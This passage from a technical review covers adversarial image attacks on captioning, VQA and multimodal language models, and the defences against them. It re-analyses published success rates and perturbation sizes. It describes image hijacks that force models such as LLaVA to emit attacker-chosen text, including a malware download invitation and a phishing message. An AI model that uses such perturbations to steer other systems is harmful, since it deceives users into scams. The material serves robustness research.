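They took 100 photographs that i-RevNet classified correctly and tried to match the features of each by perturbing an image from another class, this time within an L-infinity budget. The attack succeeded 86% of the time with a budget of 2/255, 99% with 5/255 and 100% with 10/255.

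Invertibility doesn't help because it guarantees only that different images have different features, not that those features are far apart. For example, the function $\phi(x) = x/1000$ is invertible, but it maps the very different inputs 0 and 100 to 0 and 0.1, which a decoder could easily treat as the same.

The evidence is weaker than it looks from the percentages, though. i-RevNet is a classifier, and Chaturvedi and Garain's example of success is a pair of images with the same label, "ice bear". A label can change without most of the features changing, so a matching label is weak evidence that the features match. A captioner built on i-RevNet would have been a better test.

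### A generator that matches features

Aafaq and colleagues also matched features, but trained a second network, the generator, to produce the perturbation. The generator receives a fixed random pattern and outputs noise, which they add to photographs of one class. It learns to bring the noisy photographs' features, as computed by a pretrained CNN, close to those of one image from another class. Since the generator's input never changes, the same noise apparently has to work for every photograph in the class, which is harder than fitting noise to a single image.

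Their claim to be the first to attack captioning through the encoder alone overlooks *Mimic and Fool*. Their text also gives exact-match rates of 39.3% to 66.7% for the captioner Show-and-Tell, but the results tables list those figures under another captioner, Show-Attend-and-Tell. The rates below come from the tables, with the mean L2 size of the change to the image for pixel values between −1 and 1.

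| Noise limit | Show-and-Tell, exact match | Size of change | Show-Attend-and-Tell, exact match | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 31.9% | 1.76 | 39.3% | 4.53 |
| 0.1 | 47.7% | 2.95 | 49.7% | 4.44 |
| 0.2 | 55.6% | 4.84 | 57.2% | 5.84 |
| 0.3 | 64.1% | 6.56 | 66.7% | 10.65 |

The mix-up affects the paper's main comparison, with Chen and colleagues' attacks on the classifier. Aafaq and colleagues list a success rate of 66.7% with a change of 6.555, but the rate comes from one captioner and the size of the change from the other. The correct figures for Show-and-Tell are 64.1% and about 6.56. The conclusion still holds, because a 64.1% success rate for an exact caption is far better than 34.5% for a single related word.

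If the noise sizes are comparable across papers, they also support the suspicion that *Mimic and Fool* used more noise than it needed. Its noise on Show-and-Tell is about 67 on the same scale, roughly ten times the largest value for that captioner in the table.

Xu, Wu and colleagues found Show-and-Tell much harder to attack than Show-Attend-and-Tell, which they attributed to gradients weakening as they passed back through Show-and-Tell's decoder. Chaturvedi and Garain's attack on the encoder alone sends no gradients through the decoder, and its success rates on the two captioners differed by only 2 to 7 points. Show-and-Tell was harder to attack from a blank image and easier from the tray of food. These results fit the suggestion that the difficulty came from searching through the decoder, although the encoders and training also differed.

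### From CNNs to transformers

Later captioners replaced both the CNN and the RNN with transformers, networks that use attention throughout. In *I See Dead People*, Lapid and Sipper (2023) attacked one such captioner, ViT-GPT2. They describe it as the most used image-to-text model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Its encoder is a vision transformer (ViT), which divides the picture into patches, and its decoder is the language model GPT-2.

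The attack is again feature matching, with cosine similarity in place of squared distance. For an original photograph $x$, it minimizes

$$1 - \cos\big(\phi(x_{\text{target}}),\, \phi(x^\star)\big) + \lambda\,\|x - x^\star\|_2$$

where $\lambda$ is 0.1, and an L-infinity budget limits the change. Cosine similarity compares the direction of two lists of features and ignores their overall size. Unlike *Mimic and Fool*, this objective does penalize large perturbations.

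Lapid and Sipper write that the model often produced the exact target caption, and their examples include targeted successes with a budget of 0.05, but they give no exact-match rate. They measure success by how well the new caption fits the original photograph, using a similarity score from CLIP, a model trained to match images with texts. With a budget of 0.05, the targeted attack lowered this score from 0.261 to 0.161. Any caption that is wrong for the photograph would lower the score, so this is a test for an untargeted attack.

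The scores for different budgets are also hard to compare. The score before the attack ranges from 0.261 to 0.329 across the four targeted tests, even though the budget can't affect unaltered photographs. Each test used 1,000 images and the standard deviation is about 0.024, so the difference is too large to be due to chance. The photographs or the scoring must have differed between tests.

The altered images produced the same captions on Hugging Face's hosted copy of the model. Lapid and Sipper did not know whether the company had modified the model for deployment. Deployment didn't disrupt the attack, but the hosted model presumably had the same encoder.

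Newer multimodal language models (large language models that also accept images) often share an encoder too. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attacked only the CLIP encoder of models such as LLaVA. The attack is untargeted and pushes the image's features away from the original ones. It cut captioning scores by up to 94.5% and VQA scores by up to 75.7%, while changing pixel values by no more than 4 steps out of 255.

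Their analysis leads to the same conclusion as Chen and colleagues' classifier experiment, that the attacker does better by changing the features the rest of the system uses. CLIP produces one summary vector for the whole image, called the class token, and a separate vector for each patch. Classification uses the class token, while LLaVA uses the patch vectors. Under the assumptions of Mei and colleagues, attacking the class token disturbs the patch vectors at most about a fifth as much as attacking them directly.

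### Encoders that resist matching

Chaturvedi and Garain ended by calling for encoders that resist their attack. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, trained one for multimodal language models. Their method, FARE, starts with the original CLIP encoder $\phi_{\text{org}}$ and adjusts a copy $\phi$ to minimize

$$\sum_i \;\max_{\|z - x_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \big\|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{org}}(x_i)\big\|_2^2$$

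For each training image $x_i$, the inner step searches within the budget for the altered image $z$ whose features differ most from the original ones. The outer step changes the encoder's weights to bring the features of $z$ back toward the originals. This is a form of adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacks on itself. This version needs no labels or captions.

This should stop feature matching because of the triangle inequality. If a photograph's features lie at a distance $D$ from the target's, and no change within the budget can move them by more than $r$, the attack can't get closer to the target than $D - r$. Training makes $r$ small on the training images, but doesn't guarantee a small $r$ for a new photograph.

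The loss also keeps the features of unaltered images close to CLIP's. The new encoder can therefore replace the old one in LLaVA without retraining the language model. An earlier method, TeCoA, trained the encoder to classify altered images by their ImageNet labels, which distorted the features more and gave worse captions. Training with FARE took about 0.2% as much compute as training CLIP.

Schlarmann and colleagues tested the encoder in LLaVA with full white-box attacks, a harder test than feature matching. For the targeted attacks, they used six target sentences, such as "Sell your stocks", each on 25 images, with 10,000 optimization steps. In other attacks, they tried only to make captions and answers worse. The table shows results for a budget of 4/255. CIDEr measures how closely a caption matches human descriptions, and scores can exceed 100.

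| Encoder in LLaVA | Targeted success | Captions, clean (CIDEr) | Captions, attacked | VQA, clean | VQA, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100% | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 2.0% | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 23.0% |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 0% | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% |

The robust encoder stopped every attempt to force a chosen sentence. But untargeted attacks, which can also cause harmful errors, still lowered caption scores by 60% and turned more than half of the correct VQA answers into wrong ones.

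Larger perturbations also defeat much of the protection against targeted attacks. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) retrained FARE for higher-resolution images and tested it in LLaVA with three target captions on 25 images. It partly resisted the attacks at 4/255, but at 8/255, twice the perturbation size it was trained for, they largely succeeded. Under their strongest untargeted attack at 8/255, the average caption score fell from 87.6 to 13.0 and VQA accuracy from 48.5% to 14.2%.

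Malik and colleagues blame the requirement to stay close to CLIP's original features. They replaced FARE with an encoder of the same size, adversarially trained from the start on a very large collection of images and texts. Under the same attack, it kept a caption score of 41.6 and a VQA accuracy of 25.9%, and it suppressed the targeted attacks at 8/255. It also outperformed FARE on unaltered images, with a caption score of 96.1 and a VQA accuracy of 51.9%. However, its features differ from CLIP's, so LLaVA has to be retrained to use them.

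They also adversarially trained the rest of LLaVA. With the robust encoder, this raised VQA accuracy under the strongest attack to 30.2%. With the ordinary CLIP encoder, the caption and VQA scores under attack were both zero, and the caption score on unaltered images dropped from 100.3 to 54.8. The language model could not learn to compensate for an encoder whose features an attacker can change so easily.

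*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DAFT, which keeps the image encoder easy to replace but changes how it is trained. DAFT combines a feature loss like FARE's with one that pulls an altered image's features towards its correct caption and away from the most similar wrong one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report better captioning and VQA results under attack than with FARE. In one of their examples, with a perturbation budget of 2/255, LLaVA with FARE described an altered photograph of a construction crane as a giraffe in front of a building, while LLaVA with DAFT described a crane lifting concrete.

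## Transfer tests between models and re-runs by other teams

Both groups that published attacks in 2017 tested whether adversarial images made on one model worked on another, and reported good results. Chaturvedi and Garain later found almost no transfer between captioners. The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the two models in the successful tests shared an encoder.

### From Show-and-Tell to Show-Attend-and-Tell

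Chen and colleagues made adversarial images using Show-and-Tell and tested them on Show-Attend-and-Tell. They trained both captioners on MSCOCO with Inception-v3 encoders, but fine-tuning had given the encoders different weights, and the decoders took features from different layers.

For each of 1,000 photographs, they ran the whole-caption attack with several fixed values of the constant $c$ and the cut-off $\kappa$, and kept the images that produced the exact target caption on Show-and-Tell. On the second model, they scored similarity with BLEU-4 and other measures instead of requiring an exact match, because two captioners often word their captions differently even for an ordinary photograph.

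On unaltered photographs, the two models' captions had a BLEU-4 of 0.352 with each other. This is a rough ceiling for the transfer score, because every target was a caption that Show-and-Tell had written for another photograph. If Show-Attend-and-Tell described the altered image exactly as it would describe that other photograph, its caption would score about 0.352 against the target.

The table shows some of the results. The size of the change is the root-mean-square change per pixel value, in gray levels (steps on the 0–255 scale).

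| Loss | $\kappa$ | $c$ | BLEU-4 with the target | BLEU-4 with the original caption | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 1 | 10 | 0.109 | 0.203 | 0.8 |
| Margin | 1 | 1,000 | 0.198 | 0.077 | 1.1 |
| Margin | 5 | 1,000 | 0.240 | 0.068 | 2.7 |
| Margin | 10 | 1,000 | 0.245 | 0.066 | 5.4 |
| Log-probability | – | 100 | 0.142 | 0.170 | 1.1 |
| Log-probability | – | 1,000 | 0.207 | 0.095 | 2.7 |

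At the strongest setting, the captions had almost nothing in common with the original ones and reached about 70% of the ceiling. In one example, the attack made Show-and-Tell caption a photograph of a bathroom "A man riding a wave on top of a surfboard", and Show-Attend-and-Tell captioned the same image "A man on a surfboard in the air". The target's subject transferred but its wording didn't, and the results don't include a rate for exact captions on the second model.

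Raising $\kappa$ from 5 to 10, the strongest setting, doubled the size of the change but improved the score by only 0.005.

The margin loss transferred better than the log-probability loss. Chen and colleagues based this conclusion on their strongest margin setting, which made changes twice as large as any they tried with the other loss. It also holds for changes of equal size, where the margin loss scored 0.198 against 0.142 at 1.1 gray levels and 0.240 against 0.207 at 2.7. In the white-box tests, the log-probability loss had been at least as good. The margin loss may transfer better because it works on every word until that word has a clear lead, so the target can lose some of the lead on another model and still rank first.

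Chen and colleagues also reported transfer to a third captioner, NeuralTalk2, and concluded that the choice of CNN and RNN does not significantly affect robustness. The test with Show-Attend-and-Tell supports only the RNN part of this conclusion, because it changed the decoder and added attention but kept the same type of CNN. Transfer to NeuralTalk2 would be stronger evidence, since that model normally uses a different CNN, VGG-16, but the reported transfer is hard to reconcile with Chaturvedi and Garain's findings.

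### Between MCB and N2NMN

Xu and colleagues tested transfer between their two VQA models with the 100 hand-picked photographs, questions and plausible wrong answers. Of the images made for MCB, 79 also made N2NMN give the target answer. Of those made for N2NMN, 60 also made MCB give the target answer.

These rates are surprisingly high for targeted attacks. Xu and colleagues note that earlier work on image classifiers had found that almost no targeted images made on one network transferred to another, and that attacking several networks at once worked better. They attribute their result to the image features, since MCB and N2NMN both used features from the same pretrained ResNet-152. The two models process the question and combine it with the image very differently, but they receive nearly the same features from an altered image.

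They also wrote that the result "opens the door for black-box attacks". Their own explanation makes this doubtful, because an attacker would need a model with the right encoder. The test is closer to a gray-box attack, because the attacker has the target's encoder and uses a substitute for the rest of the model. The test shows that the perturbation doesn't depend much on the part that answers the question.

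The gap between 79 and 60 is probably too large to be chance. Xu and colleagues' attack usually gave the target answer a higher probability on MCB than on N2NMN, so images made for MCB may have been able to lose more of that probability and still produce the target. N2NMN also gives fewer different answers to a question, which makes it more likely to give a plausible target answer once an attack has stopped it from giving the right one.

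### What happens with a different encoder

Chaturvedi and Garain used Show-and-Fool to alter a photograph of a tray of food, with Show-and-Tell's captions for 1,000 other photographs as targets. They gave the altered images to a Show-Attend-and-Tell model with a VGG16 encoder. It produced only 11 distinct captions, all of which fitted the tray of food. If the attack had transferred, the model should have produced hundreds of different captions about cats, surfboards and bathrooms.

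They repeated the test with other attacks and in the other direction. The repeated test included One Image Many Outputs, their own feature-matching attack, but not I-FGSM or similar gradient sign attacks.

| Attack | Made on | Tested on | Size of change | Distinct captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show-and-Fool | Show-and-Tell | Show-Attend-and-Tell | 0.6 | 11 |
| One Image Many Outputs | Show-and-Tell | Show-Attend-and-Tell | 16.5 | 15 |
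| GEM | Show-Attend-and-Tell | Show-and-Tell | 2.4 | 3 |
| Structural SVM | Show-Attend-and-Tell | Show-and-Tell | 2.0 | 5 |
| One Image Many Outputs | Show-Attend-and-Tell | Show-and-Tell | 12.6 | 82 |

Only the last row includes captions that did not fit the tray of food, and those came from just 32 of the 1,000 images.

Perturbation size alone can't explain the difference in transfer. The Show-and-Fool images had very small perturbations, and Chen and colleagues got their best transfer with changes about nine times as large. But at the weakest setting in Chen and colleagues' test, with the log-probability loss and $c = 10$, the changes were just as small as Show-and-Fool's, at 0.6 gray levels. The captions' BLEU-4 with the original ones was still only 0.280, where identical captions would score 1. One Image Many Outputs used changes three times as large as those at Chen and colleagues'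 strongest setting and still hardly affected a captioner with another encoder.

A short calculation suggests why the encoder matters so much. For a small perturbation $\delta$, the change in a model's score for the target is roughly $g \cdot \delta$, where $g$ is the gradient of the score with respect to the pixels. A white-box attack on model A points $\delta$ along A's gradient. On model B, the effect is then

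$$g_B \cdot \delta = \|g_B\|\,\|\delta\| \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. In a space of $n$ dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size. For a 299 × 299 colour image, that is about 1/518, so the perturbation would do no more to B than random noise. Real encoders learn from similar photographs, so their gradients aren't completely unrelated. But when two models share an encoder, both gradients pass back to the pixels through the same network, and they should have much more in common.

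Random noise has little effect on a captioning model. In *Learning Transferable Perturbations for Image Captioning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022) added random noise of up to 16 gray levels to each pixel value, and the captions' BLEU-4 score against human descriptions fell only from 0.349 to 0.344.

The two sets of captioning tests aren't a controlled experiment. Chen and colleagues used 1,000 starting photographs, while Chaturvedi and Garain used one, which may be easy to recognize. The two teams also used different trained copies of the captioners and different measures. A better-controlled test would combine two encoders with two decoders, train all four captioners on the same data, and compare transfer at the same perturbation size.

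A smaller test also found no transfer. *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection* (2018) gives two examples in which a captioner produced identical captions for the original and adversarial images. The paper also describes a workaround for classifiers, in which the researchers made an adversarial image on ResNet-50 and then used it as the starting point for an attack on VGG16. Both networks misclassified the result as a tennis ball, with 67.5% confidence on ResNet-50 and 99.5% on VGG16, but the distortion was more visible. This isn't transfer in the usual sense, because the attack used both networks.

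Wu and colleagues re-ran Show-and-Fool and found some transfer, but only by the weaker standard of a lower BLEU-4 score against human descriptions. They changed each pixel value by at most 16 gray levels and tested the images on a captioner trained with reinforcement learning, whose architecture and training data differed from those of the model they had attacked. The score fell from 0.349 to 0.276. They described earlier attacks as only slightly better than random noise, which understates the effect, since this drop was about 15 times the drop from noise. However, a single step of the gradient sign method lowered the score to 0.272 and took a tenth of a second per image, compared with 44 seconds for Show-and-Fool.

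Wu and colleagues think that Show-and-Fool overfits because it optimizes each image separately for so many steps. They instead trained one network to produce perturbations for any photograph, and its perturbations lowered the score to 0.238. All of these scores measure how wrong the captions were, not whether any image made the second model produce the attacker's caption, so they are of little use for judging targeted transfer.

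### Why the same attack gets different success rates

Several of the white-box attacks have been tested by more than one team or on more than one captioner. The table lists how often each attack made the captioner produce the full target caption exactly.

| Attack | Captioner | Run by | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show-and-Fool | Show-and-Tell | Chen and colleagues | 95.8% |
| Show-and-Fool | Show-and-Tell, another copy | Chaturvedi and Garain | 95.1% |
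| Show-and-Fool, constant fixed at 1 | Show-and-Tell | Xu, Wu and colleagues | 65.9% |
| GEM | Show-Attend-and-Tell, ResNet-101 | Xu, Wu and colleagues | 99.3% |
| GEM | Show-Attend-and-Tell, VGG16 | Chaturvedi and Garain | 77.1% |
| Structural SVM | Show-Attend-and-Tell, ResNet-101 | Xu, Wu and colleagues | 98.1% |
| Structural SVM | Show-Attend-and-Tell, VGG16 | Chaturvedi and Garain | 82.1% |
| GEM | Show-and-Tell, their own copy | Xu, Wu and colleagues | 44.0% |
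| GEM | Show-and-Tell, the copy used for the Show-and-Fool comparison | Xu, Wu and colleagues | 71.3% |

The first two rows show a successful replication. Chaturvedi and Garain used Chen and colleagues' official code on a different trained copy of Show-and-Tell, and chance could explain the difference between their results. Their run took 178 seconds per image, close to the time for five rounds of 1,000 steps, so it probably included the search over the constant $c$. The size of the change was also similar, at 0.6 gray levels compared with 0.5. However, the replication covers only one starting photograph.

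The 65.9% is mostly due to the settings. Xu, Wu and colleagues fixed the constant at 1, which is only the starting value in Show-and-Fool's search, so they did not retry images that failed at 1 with other values.

They also set the cut-off $\kappa$ to 10,000, the default in the released code, while Chen and colleagues' main experiments used 1. No word's score ever exceeds the others by 10,000, so the cut-off never takes effect. The attack keeps raising the scores of target words that already rank first, which competes with raising the scores of those that don't. This fits the size of the changes, which averaged about 0.9 gray levels, more than in either run with the search.

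An attack's success rate can depend heavily on a single constant. Xu, Wu and colleagues varied $\lambda$, the weight on the size of the change to the image, for GEM on Show-Attend-and-Tell. With the same photographs and targets, the attack succeeded 99.56% of the time at $\lambda = 0.001$ and 1.18% of the time at $\lambda = 100$. A success rate measured with a fixed constant therefore describes the attack only at that setting. Searching for the constant separately for each image, as Chen and colleagues did, gives a fairer idea of what the attack can do.

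GEM's drop from 99.3% to 77.1% has several possible causes. Chaturvedi and Garain attacked a captioner with a different, shallower encoder, VGG16, and started from a single photograph. Xu, Wu and colleagues' released code comes with its own pretrained captioners, so using it on another implementation probably took some adaptation. GEM also ran for 21 seconds per image, compared with 95 in the original experiment. The shallower encoder and different hardware may explain the shorter time, but the attack may also have run for fewer steps.

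On Show-and-Tell, GEM's success rate rose from 44.0% to 71.3% when Xu, Wu and colleagues switched to the copy of the model they used for the comparison with Show-and-Fool. They conclude that the results depend on which trained copy is attacked. That is plausible, but they also rewrote the attack in another software framework, adopted Show-and-Fool's tanh substitution for the pixels, and raised $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 1. The higher $\lambda$ should have made success less likely, so it can't explain the improvement. The structural SVM's success rate hardly changed, at 49.2% on one copy and 50.0% on the other, so the new copy can't be uniformly easier to attack.

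The ranking of the two methods isn't stable either. GEM did slightly better than the structural SVM on Show-Attend-and-Tell in the original experiment but worse in the re-run. On Show-and-Tell, the SVM was ahead on one copy and GEM was far ahead on the other.

Exact match makes such differences look larger. If an attack gets each word right independently with probability $p$, it gets a ten-word caption right with probability $p^{10}$, which is 90% for $p = 0.99$ and 60% for $p = 0.95$. Real errors tend to cluster, because one wrong word affects the ones after it, but exact match still makes the differences look larger. On one copy of Show-and-Tell, GEM matched 44.0% of the target captions exactly and put 66% of the target words in the right places. On the other copy, the figures were 71.3% and 89%.

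The failed captions in Chaturvedi and Garain's re-run of GEM were also close to their targets, with an average METEOR score of 0.425. Most of them would probably have counted as successes under the threshold of 0.15 that Xu and colleagues used for DenseCap.

Chaturvedi and Garain replicated Xu and colleagues' VQA attack, using their own implementation and an N2NMN they trained themselves. The attack succeeded every time, as it had for Xu and colleagues with hand-picked answers. Chaturvedi and Garain's targets were answers N2NMN had given to the same questions about other photographs, so they suited the questions, as the hand-picked answers had. The caption re-runs also took their targets from captions the models had generated, so none of these replications tests the attacks with unfamiliar sentences or unsuitable answers as targets.

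### Perturbation sizes on one scale

The papers report the size of a change in three ways, but all of them convert to a root-mean-square change in gray levels. For an L2 distance $D$ over $n$ pixel values that span a range of width $w$, and for a peak signal-to-noise ratio of $P$ decibels, the formulas are

$$\text{RMS} = \frac{255\,D}{w\sqrt{n}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{RMS} = 255 \cdot 10^{-P/20}$$

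Inception-v3's input has $299 \times 299 \times 3 = 268{,}203$ values, so $\sqrt{n}$ is about 518. Pixels range from −1 to 1, so $w$ is 2. Show-and-Fool's average L2 distance of 2.213 is therefore a root-mean-square change of about half a gray level per value.

| Experiment | Size as reported | RMS change in gray levels |
|---|---|---|
| Show-and-Fool, whole caption | L2 of 2.213, pixels from −1 to 1 | 0.5 |
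| GEM on Show-and-Tell, comparison with Show-and-Fool | L2 of 2.349, pixels from 0 to 1 | 1.2 |
| VQA attack on N2NMN, re-run | 33.8 decibels | 5.2 |
| Show-and-Fool, strongest transfer setting | L2 of 21.778, pixels from −1 to 1 | 5.4 |
| Show-and-Fool, re-run with a limit of 16 | 25.8 decibels | 13.0 |
| One Image Many Outputs on Show-and-Tell | 23.8 decibels | 16.5 |

After the conversion, GEM's change of 2.349 is about twice as large as Show-and-Fool's 2.213, because GEM's pixel range is half as wide. The VQA attack's 5.2 in the re-run is consistent with the averages below 10 that Xu and colleagues reported.

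Saving the image could weaken the attack, because the changes are only about half a gray level and ordinary image files store whole levels. If the changes followed a bell curve with a root-mean-square size of 0.54, rounding would remove nearly two thirds of them. The rest might still be enough, but an attacker would have to check the saved file.

Many later experiments use an L-infinity limit of 8 or 16 gray levels, so the root-mean-square change cannot exceed 8 or 16 either. Those maximums are about 15 and 29 times Show-and-Fool's white-box average. An attack reaches the maximum if it changes every value by the full limit, while uniform random noise within a limit of 16 has a root-mean-square size of about 9. The bound of 20 in the VQA experiments is looser than either limit, since any image within 16 levels of the original at every value also satisfies it.

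The conversion doesn't work in reverse. With pixels between −1 and 1, an L2 distance of 2.213 is enough to change one value from its minimum to its maximum, or by 255 levels. An image with a tiny average change can therefore exceed an L-infinity limit of 8.

Raising the perturbation limit from 8 to 16 gray levels makes attacks transfer much better. Wu and colleagues trained a network to produce perturbations and tested it at several limits. The captions' BLEU-4 score was 0.324 with no attack, 0.297 at a limit of 8, 0.190 at 16 and 0.064 at 32. They label this a black-box test, but the scores at 0 and 16 are identical to their results for Show-Attend-and-Tell trained on new data, the same architecture they had used to train the attack. Even with the advantage of a shared architecture, the attack lowered the score by less than a tenth at a limit of 8.

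## White-box experiments on multimodal language models

A multimodal language model still has an encoder and a decoder, but both are now transformers, and the decoder is a general-purpose large language model. In LLaVA, a CLIP encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, and a small added layer converts these into the same form as the language model's word inputs. The language model processes them along with the user's text and generates a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. OpenFlamingo instead adds extra attention layers that give the language model access to the image features. In both designs, captioning and VQA have become the same task with different prompts.

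Some of these changes help an attacker. The image features reach the decoder at every token, as in Show-Attend-and-Tell, so the gradient from a late word doesn't have to pass back through a long chain of RNN steps. Tokens can also be pieces of words, so the model can write almost any string, including web addresses and invented names, while the early captioners could use only the words in their vocabulary.

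### Chosen sentences in 2023

Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, attacked a version of OpenFlamingo with 9 billion parameters. For a photograph $x$, prompt text $z$ and target sentence $\hat{y}$, their attack solves

$$\min_{\delta}\; -\sum_{l=1}^{m} \log p(\hat{y}_l \mid \hat{y}_{<l}, z, x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

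Apart from the prompt, this is the log-probability loss that Chen and colleagues used in Show-and-Fool, with teacher forcing. The formula printed in 2023 feeds the decoder the words of the correct caption instead of the target's. This must be a mistake, because Schlarmann and Hein (2026), in *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations*, describe the same attack as feeding in the target's words.

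The table shows the results on MSCOCO photographs after 500 optimization steps. An attack counted as successful if the output contained the whole target sentence, even with other text around it.

| Target | Limit of 1 gray level | Limit of 4 gray levels |
|---|---|---|
| "Please reset your password" | 51.7% | 100% |
| "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" | 4.0% | 83.8% |

The low rates were partly due to a lack of computing time. In a test on 100 photographs with a limit of one gray level, the success rate rose from 12% after 100 steps to 56% after 500 and 83% after 5,000. Untargeted attacks, which only spoil the caption, were much quicker. Ten steps cut the average caption score by more than half, while no targeted attack had worked by then.

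Show-and-Fool's root-mean-square change averaged about half a gray level, so OpenFlamingo was vulnerable to changes almost as small as those that had worked on Show-and-Tell. The OpenFlamingo targets were also harder in one respect, because they included "Please reset your password," which is an instruction to the reader and describes no photograph. Chen and colleagues had used captions that their model also generated without an attack.

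OpenFlamingo can also take example pictures with captions before the picture it has to describe, so an attacker can alter the example pictures too. With four examples and pixel changes limited to one gray level, the attack produced the password target 53.2% of the time when it changed only the final picture, and 86.0% when it also changed the examples.

In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) tried to make a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA answer every prompt with the same sentence, an invitation to download a guide from "malware.com". They optimized the image on a large set of instructions and tested it on 1,000 new ones, counting only exact matches as successes. The success rate was 0% when changes to the image were limited to two gray levels, 94% with four and 99% with eight.

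These percentages are shares of prompts, whereas Show-and-Fool's 95.8% is a share of photographs, each with its own target. Bailey and colleagues allowed up to 12 hours on a data-centre graphics card, while Show-and-Fool needed about three minutes per image on a consumer card, though its images did not have to work across different prompts. Bailey and colleagues also rounded the pixels to whole gray levels after the optimization, so their results already include the loss from saving an image. Saving could have undone much of Show-and-Fool's perturbation.

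In *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (2023), Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues made LLaVA and PandaGPT produce chosen text, in one case a phishing message. They set no limit on the perturbation and gave examples without success rates, a gap that *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images* (2024) also points out. Their work shows that the attack is possible but provides little evidence of how often it succeeds or how visible it is.

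They also tried to extend feature matching from pictures to text by giving an image the same features as a written sentence. This failed because image features and word features occupy different regions of the model's internal space. Bailey and colleagues got the same result in informal tests. Attacks on the encoder alone can still change what a picture seems to show. One such attack, in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), makes a model describe a military tank as an ambulance.

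### The likelihood loss and the margin loss

The 2023 attacks and the main white-box attacks of 2025 and 2026 all use teacher forcing to raise the target's likelihood. In *Attention Hijacking*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain that without teacher forcing, the attack would have to compute gradients through the model's own word-by-word output, which is slow and can't run in parallel.

The proof that teacher forcing is enough for greedy decoding also holds for a transformer, because it requires only that the same inputs give the same scores. But chatbots often pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. The models in Bagdasaryan and colleagues' examples did this, with some extra weight on the most likely tokens. The model may then fail to produce the target even if every target token ranks first at its position. If each of 20 target tokens has a probability of 0.99, plain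 sampling produces the whole target 82% of the time. This falls to about 0.2% if each token has a probability of 0.73, which corresponds to a score lead of 1 over a single rival.

This is a good reason to prefer the likelihood loss, which keeps raising a token's probability after the token ranks first. A margin loss with a cut-off of 1 stops too early for a model that samples its output. A much larger cut-off would fix this but would also remove the margin loss's main advantage, which is that it optimizes only the words that have not yet reached the cut-off.

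None of these attacks minimizes a margin loss, though the margin appears in the theory behind Attention Hijacking. Wang, Liu and colleagues define it as Carlini and Wagner did and use it to argue that the target survives a change of question if the image has more influence on the reply than the question does. The loss itself is the teacher-forced likelihood plus a penalty on the attention weights:

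$$\mathcal{L}_{AR} = \sum_{(l,h)} \sum_{y} \max\Big(0,\; r - \frac{\bar{A}_{\text{img}\to y}}{\bar{A}_{\text{txt}\to y} + \tau}\Big)^2$$

Here $\bar{A}_{\text{img}\to y}$ is the average attention weight from the image tokens to target token $y$ in layer $l$ and attention head $h$, and $\bar{A}_{\text{txt}\to y}$ is the same average for the question's tokens. The small constant $\tau$ prevents division by zero. The penalty disappears once the image tokens get $r = 1.5$ times as much attention as the text tokens. Early caption attacks had no such penalty, and an attack on a known prompt doesn't need one. In a test on InternVL-2.5, the attack succeeded every time on the original question, with or without the penalty. The penalty helped only with other questions.

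*Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks* (2023) attacks transformers that read printed text in images. It explicitly extends Carlini and Wagner's loss from one label to several tokens and keeps their constant $c$, change of variable and Adam optimizer. These models output several tokens, as captioners do, but they take no prompt.

### From the smallest change to a fixed limit

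Show-and-Fool looked for the smallest perturbation that worked, by searching for the best value of $c$. Xu and colleagues' VQA attack let the perturbation grow freely up to a budget and penalized it beyond that. The newer attacks mostly use projected gradient descent (PGD), which came from research on image classifiers:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \text{clip}\big(x^{(k)} - \alpha\,\text{sign}(g),\; x-\epsilon,\; x+\epsilon\big)$$

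Each step follows the iterative gradient sign method, with step size $\alpha$ and gradient $g$. The clip function then keeps every pixel value within $\epsilon$ of the original. For example, if a pixel value starts at 100, with $\epsilon = 8$ and $\alpha = 2$, and the gradient keeps its sign, the value reaches 108 after four steps and stays there.

With PGD, the attacker doesn't have to find a constant $c$ or rely on Xu and colleagues' theorem about staying within the limit, because clipping keeps the change within it. However, PGD doesn't minimize the change within that limit, so a success at 16 gray levels doesn't show whether four would have been enough. Running the attack at several limits, as Bailey and colleagues did, recovers some of this information.

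The parameter that needs tuning is now the step size instead of $c$. Schlarmann and Hein used APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts the step size automatically, but still halved the initial step size because this made the attack stronger. Wang, Liu and colleagues found that with a fixed step size, the attack alternated between success and failure in its later stages, so they reduced the step size tenfold every 100 iterations. Without this schedule, the success rate on one target sentence fell from 100% to 90%.

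The change of variable has also come back in a new form. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, introduced an attack called VMA, which runs Adam on a variable $z$ and computes each pixel as

$$x^\star = \underline{x} + \sigma(z)\,(\overline{x} - \underline{x}), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The bounds $\underline{x}$ and $\overline{x}$ are the lowest and highest values that the budget and the legal pixel range allow. For a pixel value of 100 and a budget of 8, they are 92 and 108. Setting $z$ to 0 gives 100, setting it to 2 gives about 106, and no value of $z$ gives more than 108.

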